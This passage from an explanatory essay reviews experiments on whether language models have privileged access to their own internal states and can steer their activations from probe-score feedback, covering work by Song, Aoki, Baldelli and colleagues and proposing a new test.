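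### Privileged access

The label test lacks privileged access, philosophers' term for the special way people know their own minds. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) made this a requirement for language models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, in which Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count an accurate self-report as introspection if the reported state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly report that you have a fever, and the fever did cause your report, but you learned of it from the thermometer,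 as anyone else could.

The researchers say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. When the researchers compared only clearly low and clearly high settings, the models did no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no more accurately than another model did.

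Aoki and colleagues take Song and colleagues' idea, which concerned what a model can report, and apply it to what a model can change. They call a quantity privileged if the model can recover it because its activations encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably do so. This is narrower than the original definition in one respect, since the observer sees only the text. Someone with full access to the activations could easily measure the quantity, as the researcher does.

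The copying test involves no privileged information in this sense. The prompt contains the word "aquariums", so an observer can tell what the model should represent. The model can comply by responding to that word, without using any information about its own state.

### A score and nothing else

Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told the model that it was playing a "score maximization game" with secret criteria, and that it should get the highest score it could while replying only with one fixed sentence every turn. The game lasted 50 turns, and after each reply the model received a line such as "Score: 62".

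The score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations on the sentence to estimate the probability p that the sentence is, for example, positive in tone. In one condition the score is 100p, rounded down. In another it is 100 minus that number, so the model scores higher when its activations look negative to the probe. In a third the scores are random, from 0 to 100. The prompt is the same in all three conditions. If a model can use the score to control its activations, they should shift towards "positive" in the first condition and towards "negative" in the second.

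The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of about 250 sentences each. The probes measured positive tone in the first set, moral acceptability in the second and truth in the third. The researchers also asked the models to classify the sentences directly, for example as positive or negative, and kept these answers out of the game so that they couldn't influence it.

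In all three conditions, the tone probe's readings at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns and the models increasingly called the sentences positive, even when the score was random or rewarded lower readings. Most of the rise in the first condition was unrelated to the score, so comparing only the first and last turns would have wrongly suggested success.

The fairer comparison is between the first two conditions at the last turn. Three sets of sentences, four models, five layers and two measures (the probe and the models' own answers) make 120 tests. In 45 of them, the difference was in the right direction and statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so chance should account for only a few of the 45. The successes were unevenly spread, with 24 out of 40 tests for tone, 13 for morality and 8 for truth. Qwen3 8B had 19 out of 30, and the larger Qwen3 32B had only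 6.

All the effects were small, with Cohen's d (or its equivalent for proportions) below 0.5. Even at 0.5, a random session that rewarded positivity would have a higher reading than a random session from the other condition only about 64 per cent of the time. By comparison, in the median model that Kowalski and colleagues tested, an instruction to think about a *named* concept raised that concept's reading by about eight times its usual variation. The measures differ, since one uses a probe's output and the other a concept vector at its best layer, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

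Some of the 45 successes may not be control. The tone readings tend to rise anyway, so the model sees its score rise when positivity is rewarded and fall when the score is reversed. High scores are good news, and good news in a conversation may make the activations on the next sentence slightly more positive. This would separate the two conditions in the expected direction even if the model were not trying to raise its score. It would also affect tone more than truth, which fits the uneven results. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the random scores can't rule it out because they don't follow the drift in either direction.

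Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models show no reliable control of privileged representations. They add that success in their game would be good evidence of this ability, but failure doesn't show that a model lacks it.

### Letting another model write the sentence

If the trivial mechanism explains the earlier results, a model should be no better at moving its own activations than an outsider given the same scores. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. On each of 20 turns, a *writer* produces a new sentence and a *subject* processes it. The writer sees a score computed from the subject's activations and tries to raise or lower it over the course of the turns.

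A model that is both writer and subject could succeed in three ways. It could learn from the conversation which sentences score well, choose its sentences using some access to its own activations, or process the sentence differently regardless of who wrote it. A separate writer can't use the subject's activations to choose its words, so if such access helps, a model should do better as its own writer than with an equally skilled separate writer.

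To make the scores hard to guess from the text, the researchers used 42 different readouts. Six were familiar probes for tone, morality and truth. Most of the remaining 36 were directions without a plain meaning, including some chosen from the part of the activations that a separate language tool couldn't predict from the words. Others measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They put all 42 readouts on a common scale, where the middle 98 per cent of ordinary sentences span 100 points.

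When Gemma 4 31B wrote its own sentences, it moved its score by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen 3.5 27B moved its own by 11. The other three models in this experiment stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. The researchers checked this by estimating each model's skill as a writer and its susceptibility as a subject from the pairs in which the two were different models:

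predicted effect = average + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average is 7 points, Gemma's skill adds 15 and its susceptibility adds 2. An equally skilled outsider should then move Gemma by 24 points. Gemma would show signs of access to its own activations only if it moved itself by more than that. No model exceeded the shift expected from an equally skilled outsider by a statistically significant amount.

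The sentences that Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 3.1 wrote didn't move any model's score, including Gemma's and Qwen's. Gemma and Qwen saw the same instructions and scores with these sentences as when they wrote their own. If their success had come only from processing sentences differently, their scores should have moved whichever model did the writing. At least part of their success must therefore have come from choosing the right sentences, even though the researchers had designed most of the readouts to make that difficult.

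### Three models that shift a fixed sentence

In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues prefilled the same sentence on each of 30 turns. The model could not choose its words, so only a change in how it processed the sentence could alter the score. They tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 40 sentences.

Scores drift in this experiment as well, since the conversation gets longer with every turn. The researchers dealt with this in two steps. First, they repeated each session with random scores in place of the real ones and subtracted the result. Second, they compared sessions that told the model to maximise the score with sessions that told it to minimise the score:

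effect = (real − random) under "maximise" − (real − random) under "minimise"

These invented readings from the last turn show why both steps matter:

| Goal | Real scores shown | Random scores shown | Real − random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| Minimise | 52 | 51 | 1 |

The real sessions end 4 points apart under the two goals. Sessions with random scores end 2 points apart, so the words "maximise" and "minimise" produce 2 of the 4 points without the feedback. Compared with the random sessions, the real ones end 3 points higher under one goal and 1 point higher under the other. Real scores evidently raise this reading under both goals, perhaps because they change smoothly from turn to turn while random ones jump about. Subtracting the smaller rise from the larger removes this shared effect and leaves 2 points, which depend on the combination of feedback and goal.

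Measured like this, three of the ten models shifted their activations in the requested direction:

| Model | Effect at turn 30 (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 |
| The other seven | within 0.2 of zero |

The two Qwen models showed the effect within the first few turns and kept it. Gemma showed it only near the end, and at the last turn it was visible only in sessions where the prompt explained how the score was computed. That explanation made no difference for the Qwen models.

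These effects are tiny compared with the 24 points in free writing. The real gap is even larger, because the 24 points are movement in one direction, while the 1.8 points are the whole distance between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. However, 1.8 is an average over 42 readouts. It could come from a slight shift in all of them, or from a shift of about 19 points in four of them and none in the rest. Those would be quite different abilities, and Baldelli and colleagues leave open which functions of the activations a model can control and why.

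### Finding the target is a separate problem

These results don't show that models lack control in general, because the feedback game requires a model to find out which internal change raises the score before it can make that change. The copying test requires only that the model make the change, since an instruction such as "Think about aquariums" names the target.

The first part is hard. Suppose a model could nudge its activations in any direction it liked. In a space of d dimensions, a random nudge of length L typically moves the reading along one particular direction by only about

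L / √d

With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the nudge. Finding an arbitrary direction from such readings generally takes as many different nudges as there are dimensions, but the sessions last only 30 or 50 turns. Even if the model only had to search the 32 to 128 dimensions that Li and colleagues consider controllable, it could run out of turns. It would also have to vary its state on purpose, because a fixed sentence produces little natural variation to learn from. People in neurofeedback experiments usually train for hours or days while their brains physically change, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed throughout the conversation.

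This defence works better for Baldelli and colleagues' arbitrary directions than for the three probes that Aoki and colleagues used, because tone, morality and truth are among the first targets almost anyone would try. A model that could think about "cheerful" for a few turns, check the score, and then try "gloomy" should find the target well within 50 turns. The models mostly failed to do this, which suggests that they are bad at experimenting with their own states, at least during a conversation. It doesn't show that they can't produce those states on request.

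Neither design could detect a model's ability to control a named concept. Baldelli and colleagues sometimes tell the model that the score measures tone. A model that responded by representing the sentence more positively from the first turn would be doing what Lindsey's models do with aquariums. But it would do the same in the sessions with random scores, so subtracting those sessions would remove the effect. Aoki and colleagues give the same instruction in every condition, so any response to the instruction alone cancels out there too. Both comparisons are appropriate for studying what models learn from feedback, but a result of zero is compatible with excellent control of named concepts, including the graded control that many open-weight models show.

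### Small, but not word priming

The three positive results are more important than their size suggests. In the sessions where the model wasn't told the criterion, the prompt contained no word for the target, no examples and no sum to work out. The real and random sessions differed only in their digits. The two Qwen models did equally well in the sessions without a stated criterion, so the effect can't come from attention carrying a word forward from the prompt. Output preparation is also unlikely to explain it. When the sentence is the same on every turn, the model never learns which other sentence would score better, so it has no particular text to prepare.

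Instructed retrieval might still explain the effect, in an unusual form. The earlier copies of the sentence remain in the conversation, each with slightly different activations and followed by its score. If "maximise" led some attention heads to draw more information from the copies that scored well, the next copy would inherit a little of whatever distinguished them. The model would be retrieving its own earlier states, which no reader of the transcript could do. To test this, researchers could block attention from the current copy to the earlier ones and see whether the effect disappears. Baldelli and colleagues say that the source of the effect is unknown and that interventions on the activations could reveal it.

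Even this would not show that a model senses its own state, because the researcher measures the state and the model reads the score in the text. The score is like the thermometer in Song and colleagues' example. The model does change its activations in a way that improves the next score.

This ability may also be separate from the one the copying test measures. Qwen 3.6 27B came second here but was one of three models that could hardly follow Kowalski and colleagues' timed instructions.

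A simpler game, which nobody appears to have tried, could combine the two kinds of experiment. The prompt would list three words, such as "aquariums, trumpets, volcanoes", and explain that the score depends on one of them without saying which. The model would then copy the same sentence turn after turn and try to raise its score. All three words would appear in every session, so priming would favour none of them, and the model could learn which one counted only from the scores. If the representation of aquariums grew only when aquariums determined the score, the model would be choosing what to represent based on its results. Because the search would be short and most models can already strengthen any of the three on request, a failure here would be much more informative than a failure to find one direction among thousands.
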